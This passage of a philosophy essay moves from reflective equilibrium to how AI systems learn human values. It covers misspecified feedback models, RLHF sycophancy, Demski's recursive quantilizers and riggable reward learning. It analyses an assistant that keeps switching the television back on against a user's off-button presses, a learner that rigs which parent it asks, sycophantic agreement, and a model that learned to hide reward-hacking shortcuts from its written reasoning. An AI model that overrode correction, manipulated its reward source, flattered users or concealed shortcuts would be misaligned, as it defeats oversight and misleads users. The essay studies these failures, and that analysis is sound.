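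Real people are rarely so consistent. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone with far-right commitments still sees some appeal in equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in them. Reflection might give him reasons to take these values more seriously. So Kelly and McGrath have a strong argument against treating equilibrium as proof, but a weaker one against using the method.

We can show that one standard is better than another without showing that either is good. The killer, for example, could improve his standards by learning to discount judgments that depend on the order in which he considers cases, and still believe that he should kill people.

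### Reshuffled prejudices

The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected more broadly in 1979 that when we fit our moral convictions together, we merely reshuffle our prejudices. In his view, nobody had given a reason to think that a moral claim is more credible because someone starts out believing it strongly.

Bayes' rule shows how the evidential weight of agreement among convictions depends on their reliability. Suppose seven convictions independently support a principle, and each multiplies the odds that the principle is true by r, so together they multiply the odds by r⁷. If each conviction is slightly informative, with r = 1.5, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 17. If they are uninformative prejudices, with r = 1, their agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If they tend to be wrong, with r = 2/3, their agreement multiplies the odds by about 0.06, so it is strong evidence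 against the principle.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that someone who has considered the alternatives and removed her contradictions is usually more credible than someone who has done neither. This is plausible if her convictions were at least slightly informative to begin with. Brandt argues that coherence cannot show whether her initial convictions were informative.

### Conversion

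Michael DePaul's radical version of reflective equilibrium allows a person to replace a great many of her moral convictions, as she may need to if most of them are prejudices. She might read Marx or Nietzsche and adopt moral beliefs that have little connection with her old ones, which get no priority for having come first. Catherine Elgin gives initially tenable commitments a presumption in their favour. She points out that beliefs may fit together only because someone has ignored whatever conflicts with them, and she thinks that initial commitments help to guard against this. But she allows new considerations to displace those commitments when there is a reason for the change, so she and DePaul disagree mainly about the burden of proof.

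Elgin's presumption might have protected Tom, but it might also have slowed down the novelist Vasily Grossman, whose moral development MacIntyre describes. Grossman began as a compliant Soviet writer and became, in Lutz's words, "a courageous witness against Soviet tyranny". DePaul needs another way to distinguish Grossman from Tom. He proposes that people look after their capacity for moral judgment as well as their arguments. According to the publisher's description of DePaul's book, an inquirer should consider how her life and her experience of literature, film and theatre have affected this capacity, and try to make sure it is neither naive nor corrupted.

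Knight similarly recommends a balanced range of formative activities and attention to other people's beliefs. We can check for balance, at least roughly, without first deciding who is right. Grossman had reported from Stalingrad and Treblinka, whereas Tom has heard six months of lectures by one man. Corruption is harder to check for. Kass thinks films and jokes have corrupted our capacity for revulsion, and Anna might think a squeamish upbringing corrupted hers.

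MacIntyre's life shows that someone can return to an old belief without returning to the standard behind it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts, in the 1950s he held that religious belief rests on authority alone and is exempt from rational examination. After criticism from an atheist and a Christian, he rejected this position in 1970 as "both false and dangerous". By then he was an atheist. He later returned to Christianity, but as part of a worldview he was prepared to defend by argument.

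### Four tests for improvement

We could test a change by asking whether the person would have accepted it by her *old* standard. Tom's change fails this test, because he used to question anyone who discouraged doubt. But any change that a bad standard supports will pass. If Ruth believes whatever her teacher says, and he tells her to believe his dishonest son instead, her old standard supports the switch. The test can also rule out very good changes. A planter who gave slaves' testimony no weight could not, by that standard, have learned from slaves that he was wrong to ignore them.

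MacIntyre's demand for an explanation of the earlier error handles the planter's case better, since the planter's power and profits explain why he did not listen. But such explanations are easy to produce. Tom's leader blames selfishness for Tom's former doubts, Kass blames popular culture for people's loss of revulsion, and Anna thinks her disgust was responding to the risk of infection. Anna's explanation has an advantage over the leader's, which fits whatever Tom feels, because hers could have turned out to be false, for instance if the students had found bloodless frauds as disgusting as soiled sheets. Insisting on an explanation would also block some good changes. Many people stopped treating left-handedness as a sign of bad character without knowing why anyone had done so.

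A third test is whether several independent lines of support favour the new standard. This counts against Tom, who has only the leader's word. But support can look more independent than it is. In the early twentieth century, supporters of eugenics cited biologists, doctors, social workers and clergymen in favour of letting experts decide who should have children, with little regard for the views of the people affected. Much of this support depended on the same mistaken assumption, that poverty and crime were largely hereditary. And sometimes one line of support is enough. If a villager always trusts the elders' judgment of who deserves punishment, and they condemn a man who was with her at the time of the crime, that alone is enough reason for her to trust them less.

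The last test is whether the person would have ended up with the same standard if she had met the arguments in a different order. With fixed likelihoods, the order makes no difference, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 1/2 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. The order can matter a great deal when standards change along the way. Suppose a student trusts two teachers, each of whom will tell him that the other is unreliable. If he stops listening to a teacher as soon as someone he trusts calls her unreliable, he will end up trusting whichever teacher he met first. He would do better to hear both before dismissing either.

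Tom passes this test easily, because the commune's library contains only the leader's books and he would reach the same conclusions whatever order he read them in. The test might also block a change that requires preparation. Someone who meets a rival tradition's conclusions before learning its basic ideas may reject those conclusions for good, even if she would have accepted them after learning the tradition as a second first language. Rawls granted that the course of a person's reflection may affect which principles she settles on.

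It makes sense to use the tests together, since a bad change that passes one will often fail another. How much each test should count is itself a question about evidence, and people with different standards may answer it differently. Some of the tests can at least be run as experiments. Anna can't go back and read the psychology before Kass, but researchers could have two groups read them in opposite orders and see whether both end up giving disgust the same weight.

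## What do AI systems that learn human values hold fixed, and what happens when it is wrong?

Anna could reconsider how much her disgust counts once she had read some psychology. An AI system that learns what people value usually relies on a standard of evidence that its designers chose before it received any data, and it may be unable to reconsider that choice.

### Hypotheses, data and a feedback model

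It is hard to write down what people want precisely enough for a computer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which scored well by going round in circles and never finished the race. Value learning is an alternative to writing the goal down. In one well-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and infers a *reward function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much those people value it.

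A value learner starts with several hypotheses about someone's reward function and collects data, such as her choices. The feedback model gives the probability of those data under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then gives the new odds.

Even a program trained by button presses needs a model of what the feedback means. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a program by rewarding and punishing it. When the program moved to a bad place and then returned to where it had started, people tended to reward the return more than they punished the mistake. Suppose the program loses one point for the mistake and earns one for each of three steps back. If it treats the presses as points to collect, it gains two points per round trip, so it will keep making the mistake in order to correct it. Given the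 same presses, a program that treats them as comments on its latest action will learn to avoid the bad place.

The most common feedback model is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often. If R(c) is the reward of option c, then

P(c | R) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ the person had. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more and more reliably. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, people choose it 70% of the time when β is about 0.85, and 95% of the time when β is 3.

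This formula is a standard of evidence because it determines what a choice is evidence for and, through β, how strong that evidence is. It plays the same role as the 80% and 20% in Anna's calculation about disgust. It can cover many kinds of evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations of a task, to comparisons between two courses of action, and to a person switching the machine off, which is treated as a choice between letting it continue and stopping it.

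Even with a perfect feedback model, the learner would find out only what people value. Gabriel points out that people can be mistaken about what they ought to do, so learning from their existing choices isn't enough to make an AI system ethical. If the feedback model is bad, the learner may not even find out what people value.

### A habit

Suppose Leo would rather spend his evenings reading, but from habit he watches television on 70% of them. An AI assistant is trying to find out which he prefers. It considers only two hypotheses, that he prefers television and that he prefers reading, and gives them even odds. Its feedback model is that people choose what they prefer 70% of the time.

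Over 20 evenings, Leo watches television 14 times and reads 6 times. Each evening of television multiplies the odds that he prefers it by 0.7/0.3, and each evening of reading divides them by the same amount. The odds become

(0.7/0.3)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.7)⁶ = (7/3)⁸ ≈ 880

to 1 for the wrong answer. If the pattern continues for another 20 evenings, they rise to about 770,000 to 1. More data makes the assistant more confident in its mistake.

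The data also show no sign of a problem. The assistant predicts that someone who prefers television will watch it on 70% of evenings, and Leo does. If he watched on 90% of evenings, an engineer could see that neither hypothesis fitted well and suspect the feedback model. The assistant would just become more certain, because it can only compare the hypotheses it has.

We could add a third hypothesis, that Leo prefers reading but watches television out of habit, which also implies that he watches television 70% of the time. Every sequence of evenings is as probable under this hypothesis as under the one that he simply prefers television, so the odds between them stay where the designers set them, however long the assistant observes him. The assistant could ask Leo, but then it needs a feedback model for his answers, because people sometimes say they prefer reading when they do not.

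### Splitting behaviour into values and a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that Leo's case is an instance of a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which stands for all her rationality and biases and turns rewards into behaviour. Her *policy* π specifies what she would do in every situation, so

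p(R) = π.

They assume that the learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and further observation cannot help. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the same policy.

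The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three degenerate explanations. Applied to Leo, these are:

- He values nothing, and just behaves as he does.
- He values doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always does what he values most.
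- He values doing anything except what he does, and always does what he values least.

All three predict Leo's behaviour perfectly. They are also about as simple as an explanation can be, because any explanation has to generate his policy and these add very little to it. There is also a fourth, which reverses both the correct reward function and the correct planner. On this account, Leo hates everything he really values and plans his life to get as little as possible of what he wants. It needs hardly any more code than the correct account, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

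These results hold for any reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that a correct explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and that the order of questions can change what someone says about her own values.

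Simplicity helps more in reflective equilibrium, where Freivogel's simulated agents agreed more often when they gave simplicity more weight. But those agents started with opinions about what is right, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner starts with only behaviour.

People can judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" that we did not learn by observation. One might be that someone who regrets an evening probably did not want to spend it that way. Leo's expressions of regret are part of his behaviour, so the degenerate explanations account for them too. We need a standard on which regret counts before we can treat those expressions as evidence that he prefers reading. The theorem shows that a learner must get such a standard from somewhere other than the behaviour it observes, not that value learning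 is impossible.

### How accurate does the feedback model have to be?

No feedback model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause only small mistakes about values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which mistakes the Boltzmann model can tolerate. With unlimited data, a system using the model correctly identifies the best course of action as long as the person's best option in each situation is also the one she is most likely to choose. If Leo's habit were weaker and he read on 55% of evenings, the assistant would eventually conclude that he prefers reading, although it would be wrong about how reliably he chooses. If he read on only 45% of evenings, it would conclude the opposite about his preference.

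A stricter test is whether the learner ranks every course of action correctly. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model passes this test if its only mistake is the value of β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this mistake is fairly harmless. If someone chooses twice as consistently as the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which leaves their order unchanged. This could still matter if a system weighed one person's wishes against another's, because more consistent people would seem to care more. The paper's guarantees also hold under other errors, provided that a reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. In Leo's case, the reward function that best explains his choices is the reverse of his own.

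Mistakes about other parameters cause more trouble. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all courses of action identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. They found that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, the reward function it learns can differ from the true one by 0.5.

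For example, suppose a learner assumes that people value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now. Gaining 90 now and losing 100 next year is then worth nothing, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. So is gaining 90,000 now and losing 100,000 next year. The learner can therefore add gains and losses of any size in this ratio to a person's inferred values without changing how well those values fit her choices. But if she actually values next year's benefits at 0.91, the larger pair is worth −1,000 to her, which may outweigh everything she cares about.

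The theorem shows that a learner could end up with such values in the worst case, not that it usually will. A learner that ruled out strange reward functions in advance might avoid them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but note that one would have to be sure not to rule out the true values as well. They also proved that in the standard models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Sometimes these errors matter little. If Leo chose television 50.1% of the time instead of 49.9%, a learner might infer the opposite preference, but he would hardly care which he got.

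Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identified assumptions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the feedback model. If those assumptions hold, more accurate models of human psychology will improve value learning. Skalse and Abate reply that one of the assumptions is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia did not establish whether it normally holds.

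Simulations suggest that the problem also occurs outside worst cases. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a distant one. A learner that assumes she can see both will underestimate how much she would value the distant one.

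People are also still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone like a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. What a system can learn from watching her depends on what it can assume about how she learns. If it can assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can find the best option by copying her latest choice, but it cannot reliably tell how much better that option is. If it can assume that she follows the Boltzmann model and that her own estimates become accurate fast enough, it can recover the rewards themselves (up to a constant) from how often she chooses each option. Leo's habit never fades, so he fits neither assumption.

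### Uncertainty and deference

One proposal for making AI systems safe is to keep them uncertain about what people want. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot then has a reason to watch her, ask questions and let her switch it off, because her actions are evidence about the reward they share.

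Leo's assistant shows how this works. Suppose it can switch on the television at eight every evening, which is worth 10 if he prefers television and −10 if he prefers reading. It can also let him decide, and its feedback model implies that he will decide correctly 70% of the time. At even odds, switching on the television without consulting him has an expected value of 0, while letting him decide is worth

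0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.

So the assistant should let Leo decide. But after the 20 evenings, its odds are 880 to 1. Switching on the television is now worth almost 10 by its estimate, and letting him decide is worth about 7, because it expects him to choose wrongly 30% of the time. So it should switch on the television without consulting him.

If Leo presses the off button, the assistant counts that as one more choice by someone who is right 70% of the time. The odds that he prefers television fall from 880 to 1 to about 380 to 1, so the assistant still has good reason to switch it on again. If it treats each press as new evidence, Leo has to press the button nine times before it concludes that he probably prefers reading.

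The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain system defers to people because it expects to learn from them. Once it has learned what it expects to learn, that reason disappears. The system may still be uncertain, but if it expects people to tell it nothing more about the matter, it can do whatever is best on average over the remaining hypotheses instead of deferring.

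Suppose the designers find out about the habit and want to replace the feedback model. The assistant assigns a probability of 880/881 to Leo's preferring television, and a corrected model would lead it to conclude that he prefers reading. By its current estimate, then, the correction would almost certainly introduce a mistake. The assistant is like someone using what Lewis calls an immodest method, one that, by its own estimates, is more accurate than its rivals. It started out uncertain about Leo's values but not about how his choices relate to them, so evidence about those choices could not make it doubt the feedback model.

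A defender of the proposal can correctly reply that if the feedback model is right, the assistant should overrule Leo, because he prefers television and pressed the button by mistake. But this means that the safety of the arrangement depends on the feedback model. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing work by Smitha Milli and colleagues on robots and obedience, warn that a misspecified model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

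The assistant would be easier to correct if it had started with the hypothesis about the habit. After 20 evenings it would still give roughly even odds that Leo prefers television, and one press of the off button would change those odds to 3 to 7, low enough for it to stop. This works only if the assistant assumes that habit affects his evenings but not his use of the button. Otherwise, the two hypotheses could also explain the button presses equally well.

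### What current language-model training holds fixed

Chatbot developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

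The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. This formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1. Before anyone fits it, the developers have also made other decisions about evidence. They choose the raters and tell them what to look for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the resulting comparisons as judgments that people make under instructions, in a particular culture, and often in a hurry. It notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even if it is wrong.

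*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways real preferences don't fit the formula. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of rewards can represent those preferences. Raters also differ. If half always prefer short answers and half always prefer detailed ones, each kind of answer wins half of the comparisons, as if everyone were indifferent. The paper cites a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal such groups, and that developers would need rankings of three or more answers.

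More comparisons do not always correct a wrong ranking. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking control programs for machines, compares a program that scores 1 on 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest with a steadier one that averages 0.85. The higher score wins each comparison, so the first program wins about 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry methods therefore rank it higher, although its average is only 0.7, and their estimated confidence in this ranking grows with more data. In the same way, a less reliable chatbot could rank above a more reliable one when raters compare one answer from each at a time.

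The best-studied consequence of misleading feedback is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains it in two steps. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, agreement gets a higher reward. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing gets one more unit of reward than correcting the user. Multiplying the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, raises the rate to 54%. With training pressure twice as strong, the rate reaches 76%.

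Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, giving it more to choose from increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

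Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy more to people's preferences than to a failure of reward modelling. This seems right, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also predict their preference for agreement. The mistake is to treat raters' preferences as evidence of what is good without allowing that they may like an answer because it flatters the user or because they share the user's misconception.

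Developers do correct such mistakes, usually between versions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI had changed how much weight it gave users' ratings as evidence, and it reversed the change because people noticed flattery that the ratings had rewarded.

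Other developers rely partly on written principles. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its verdicts replace many of the raters' comparisons. Anthropic replaced its published principles with a much longer document in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its published guidelines several times. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, since written rules need not share the raters' biases. But during any one round of training, the principles and the model that interprets them are as fixed as the raters' instructions were.

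### Differences from an ideal Bayesian

Leo's assistant is an ideal Bayesian learner with a bad feedback model. Language models differ from it in ways that make some of these problems worse and others less serious.

The assistant keeps track of how probable each hypothesis is, but developers usually fit a reward model by a method much like logistic regression, which produces one set of rewards and no measure of uncertainty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, the data do not determine what the rewards should be for answers unlike any that people have compared. An ideal Bayesian would be uncertain about such answers, but a reward model still gives each one a definite score.

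Training then favours the answers with the highest scores, which are often the ones where the reward model is most wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture of what people would really accept and something irrelevant that happens to correlate with it. In one of its examples, the reward predicts acceptance well in the training data, but optimising it makes acceptable answers rarer. For instance, confident answers may usually be correct, while the most confident ones come from a model that has learned to sound certain about everything.

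The argument about deference applies less directly to ordinary chatbot training, however. The assistant in that argument uses its feedback model to decide what to do, so it has a reason to resist a new one. In chatbot training, the developers' software applies the Bradley–Terry formula, and the resulting language model need not use that formula or aim at high reward. Developers can therefore replace the formula in the next version without persuading the current model that the replacement is better.

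Developers also train language models on a great deal of writing about people. Given a description of Leo's evenings, a model may well generate the hypothesis that he watches television from habit, which was never available to his assistant. But what a model picks up from this writing does not automatically affect how it learns from raters. Its output could correctly describe how raters reward flattery while its developers go on training it with a formula that counts every preference for a flattering answer as evidence that the answer is better.

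## Should an AI system be able to revise how it learns values?

Developers can replace the formula they use to learn from raters, but only after someone notices that it is wrong. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was embarrassing. A subtler mistake about what counts as evidence might go unnoticed through many versions of a chatbot. One response is to build systems that can improve how they learn from people, much as Anna improved how she learned.

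### Learning normativity

In *Pointing at Normativity*, a series of online posts he began in 2020, the AI researcher Abram Demski calls this aim *learning normativity*. He uses "normativity" to mean roughly what people convey with the word "should". His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though adults make mistakes and nobody can state all the rules. A child who only imitated adults would copy their mistakes. Correct usage also isn't just whatever speakers approve of, since they sometimes correct themselves. Every source of information about correct usage is fallible, yet nearly everyone learns it.

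Demski thinks that a system learning values should likewise treat no feedback as perfect, and should be able to discover that it has misread a whole class of remarks. Suppose Leo says that some of last week's films were good. Taken literally, his remark could be true even if all of them were good. A better listener infers that not all of them were, because Leo would have said so if they were. A system that learns to listen this way should reinterpret what Leo told it earlier.

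He also assumes that there is no perfect *loss function*, the formula whose value a learner tries to minimize. Designers usually mean that good outcomes lie roughly in a certain direction, but a formula specifies an exact target. Value learning replaces a formula for what is good with a formula for learning what is good, which may be wrong too. Designers could have the system learn that second formula, but they would then need a third for learning the second. Demski proposes that the system learn at every level. People can't give feedback on infinitely many levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others, as a preference for simple explanations might.

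Finally, he demands process-level feedback, which is feedback on how a system reached an answer. Suppose an assistant believes that Leo's values are whatever his button presses indicate, even if it has manipulated him into pressing. This belief predicts the presses perfectly, so no further press will count against it. Leo could still reject it if he could see the assistant's reasoning and give feedback on that.

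A Bayesian learner can in principle accept such an objection by giving the offending hypothesis a probability of zero, but it learns very little from doing so. Suppose it gives four hypotheses 25% each, and two of them involve the same kind of manipulation. If Leo rules out one of the two, the remaining three each rise to 33%, including the other manipulative one. To lower that one too, the learner needs criteria for what makes a hypothesis bad. Designers could put these criteria in a separate supervising program, but then nobody could correct that program in the same way. Demski therefore wants feedback to reach the whole process, including the part that handles feedback.

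Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, doubts that language supports it as well as Demski thinks. Journalists and novelists follow different norms and share no single ideal of correct usage. He also points out that systems that examine themselves may not all reach the same conclusions about feedback. Such disagreement would be a serious problem in ethics, where Anna and Kass already draw different lessons from similar cases.

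### Recursive quantilizers

Demski tried to meet these demands with a design built out of *quantilizers*. A quantilizer is a program that looks for a good option rather than the best one, in case its measure of "best" is wrong. Given a value function V, a distribution S of fairly safe options, and a fraction p, it picks at random from the top fraction p of S, as ranked by V.

For example, let S be the plans that a careful employee might write, and suppose that one in 100,000 of them would be disastrous. If p is 1%, the chance of picking a disastrous plan is at most

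(1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,000,

even if V mistakenly ranks every disaster at the top. A program that always took the top-ranked plan could pick a disaster every time.

Someone still has to supply V, S and p. In Demski's design, other quantilizers choose them:

1. Combine a value function, a safe distribution, a fraction and an ordinary output o, such as a plan, into one bundle (V, S, p, o).
2. Draw three bundles from a starting distribution. Take V from one, S from another and p from the last, and run a quantilizer with them. Its output is a new bundle.
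3. Make two more bundles in the same way, and combine all three as before. Each extra level triples the number of starting bundles, so ten levels need 3¹⁰ = 59,049.
4. Continue until another level would no longer change the mix of bundles. Demski calls such a mix *stationary*. Then draw one bundle from it and use its output.

A much simplified case shows how the levels interact. Suppose there are only careful and reckless bundles, and the new bundle is careful whenever at least two of the three that produced it are. If a share x of the bundles is careful at one level, the share at the next is

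3x² − 2x³.

Starting from 60%, the share rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five levels. Starting from 40%, it falls to 3%. Once the system is all careful or all reckless, it stays that way, and the starting distribution determines which of the two it reaches.

The system is therefore uncertain about which starting distribution to use, and learns about it from feedback. A person can object to a plan, to a value function, or to the way the system chooses value functions. The system learns from all three kinds of objection in the same way, by lowering the probability of starting distributions that tend to produce bundles of the kind she objected to.

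Demski himself reported two failures. One is in the step that turns a person's remark into a change in probabilities. Someone has to decide in advance how a remark like "that plan was too risky" should affect the probabilities of the bundles, and this translation never changes. Even if the system discovers a better way to interpret people, it keeps using the old translation for their feedback, so it still has a fixed feedback model, as Leo's assistant did.

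The other failure arises when the starting distribution contains harmful bundles. These could choose successors that look harmless but have subtle faults, and then disappear from the mix. A person who inspected the final bundles would find no trace of the original harmful ones to object to. If she found them at the start, she could remove them individually, but because nothing had selected them, the system could not learn from their removal what else to avoid. Demski considered allowing only starting distributions that are already stationary, so that any harmful bundles would stay visible, but he did not know how to find such distributions without running the suspect bundles.

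The researcher John Wentworth suggested that the system instead treat everything it gets from people as an attempt to communicate. It could treat even its own source code as a message from programmers who expected the code to learn human values well, and so might recognise errors in the code. Demski replied that this builds in a particular theory of communication, which the system might never improve on. In principle, the system could look for errors in that theory too, since the theory is part of its code, but it would have to use the theory to find them.

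### Would a fixed method be good enough?

Rohin Shah, who discussed Demski's proposal in a newsletter on AI alignment, doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels of abstraction, because they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, someone might accept "treat consent as decisive" as a general rule, even though they would never accept that a patient's agreement justified an operation if the patient had been lied to. If such rules governed everything at lower levels, one careless answer about a rule could do more damage than many wrong ratings.

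Shah also thinks Demski may be asking for more than we need. An imperfect fixed method of interpreting feedback could still lead to good outcomes, especially if the system has learned a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful and accept correction. He suspects the Boltzmann model has succeeded largely because it treats feedback as uncertain, not because it describes people accurately.

Uncertainty of that kind would not have helped Leo's assistant, which allowed for mistakes but not for a habit. But Shah makes a good point about accepting correction, because a fixed method does much less harm if people can replace it. Demski's reply, which Shah found more persuasive than the original argument, is that if we could say what was wrong with a system that learns at every level, we could tell the system, and it would take that into account. On this view, the best such system would be one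 that we could not improve on in any way we could describe. That goal is attractive, but recursive quantilizers do not reach it, because of the fixed translation.

### Riggable learning

There is also an argument that leaving standards open is dangerous. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one of her parents which career to pursue and adopts the answer as her goal. She can expect a reward of 10 if her goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor, which is harder. She already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She wants as much reward as possible under whichever goal she adopts, so she asks her mother.

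Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. To define the term, let π be a policy, h a complete history of what the learner does and observes, and R(h) the reward function it ends up with after h (or the average, if h leaves several possible). The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) R(h)

is the same for every policy π, where the sum runs over all histories. This must also hold from any point partway through. For the child, the sum is the banker's reward function if she asks her mother and the doctor's if she asks her father, so the process is riggable.

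Suppose asking her mother also lowers the child's reward by one, whichever career is right. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But she would have done better by both reward functions she was considering if she had asked her father (10 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's). Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to losses like this under some relabeling of its reward functions.

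Even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals assigned to the two colors. The chance that its goal will be for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps them, its goal will be for its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve. To exclude this too, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if her parents always agreed.

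They tested these ideas with a program on a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The program could visit a parent or go straight for one of the objects. If it went straight for an object, it counted each career as half right. For comparison, they trained a corrected program for which the right career was whichever one the mother would name, whether or not it asked her.

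| What the program knew | What the ordinary program did | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
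| They agree, but on an unknown answer | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary program avoided asking the parents when both would have said "doctor", because that answer would have lowered its score. Tom's leader keeps visitors away for a similar reason.

The correction is to define the system's goal by what would have happened otherwise. A system told to pursue whatever goal we write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. We can instead tell it to pursue the goal we would have written if we had never switched it on, which it can't change by forging a note.

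Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance. This is a strong reason to fix the most basic standards of a system that acts on what it is learning, but a weaker one in ordinary chatbot training, where the model need not aim at reward at all.

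An uninfluenceable learner could also revise derived standards. It could discover that people watch television from habit, or that disgust responds to infection, and change how it weighs viewing and disgust as evidence. But the envelope excludes some good revisions. If Anna first heard about the psychology of disgust from an AI system, the envelope would contain the opinion she held before. A learner that ignores every change it has caused in people's views avoids rewarding itself for manipulating them, but it also ignores what they have learned from its good arguments.

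### When feedback on reasoning misfires

Process-level feedback requires some access to how a system reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may be tempted to penalise bad reasoning that appears there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning as well.

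Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

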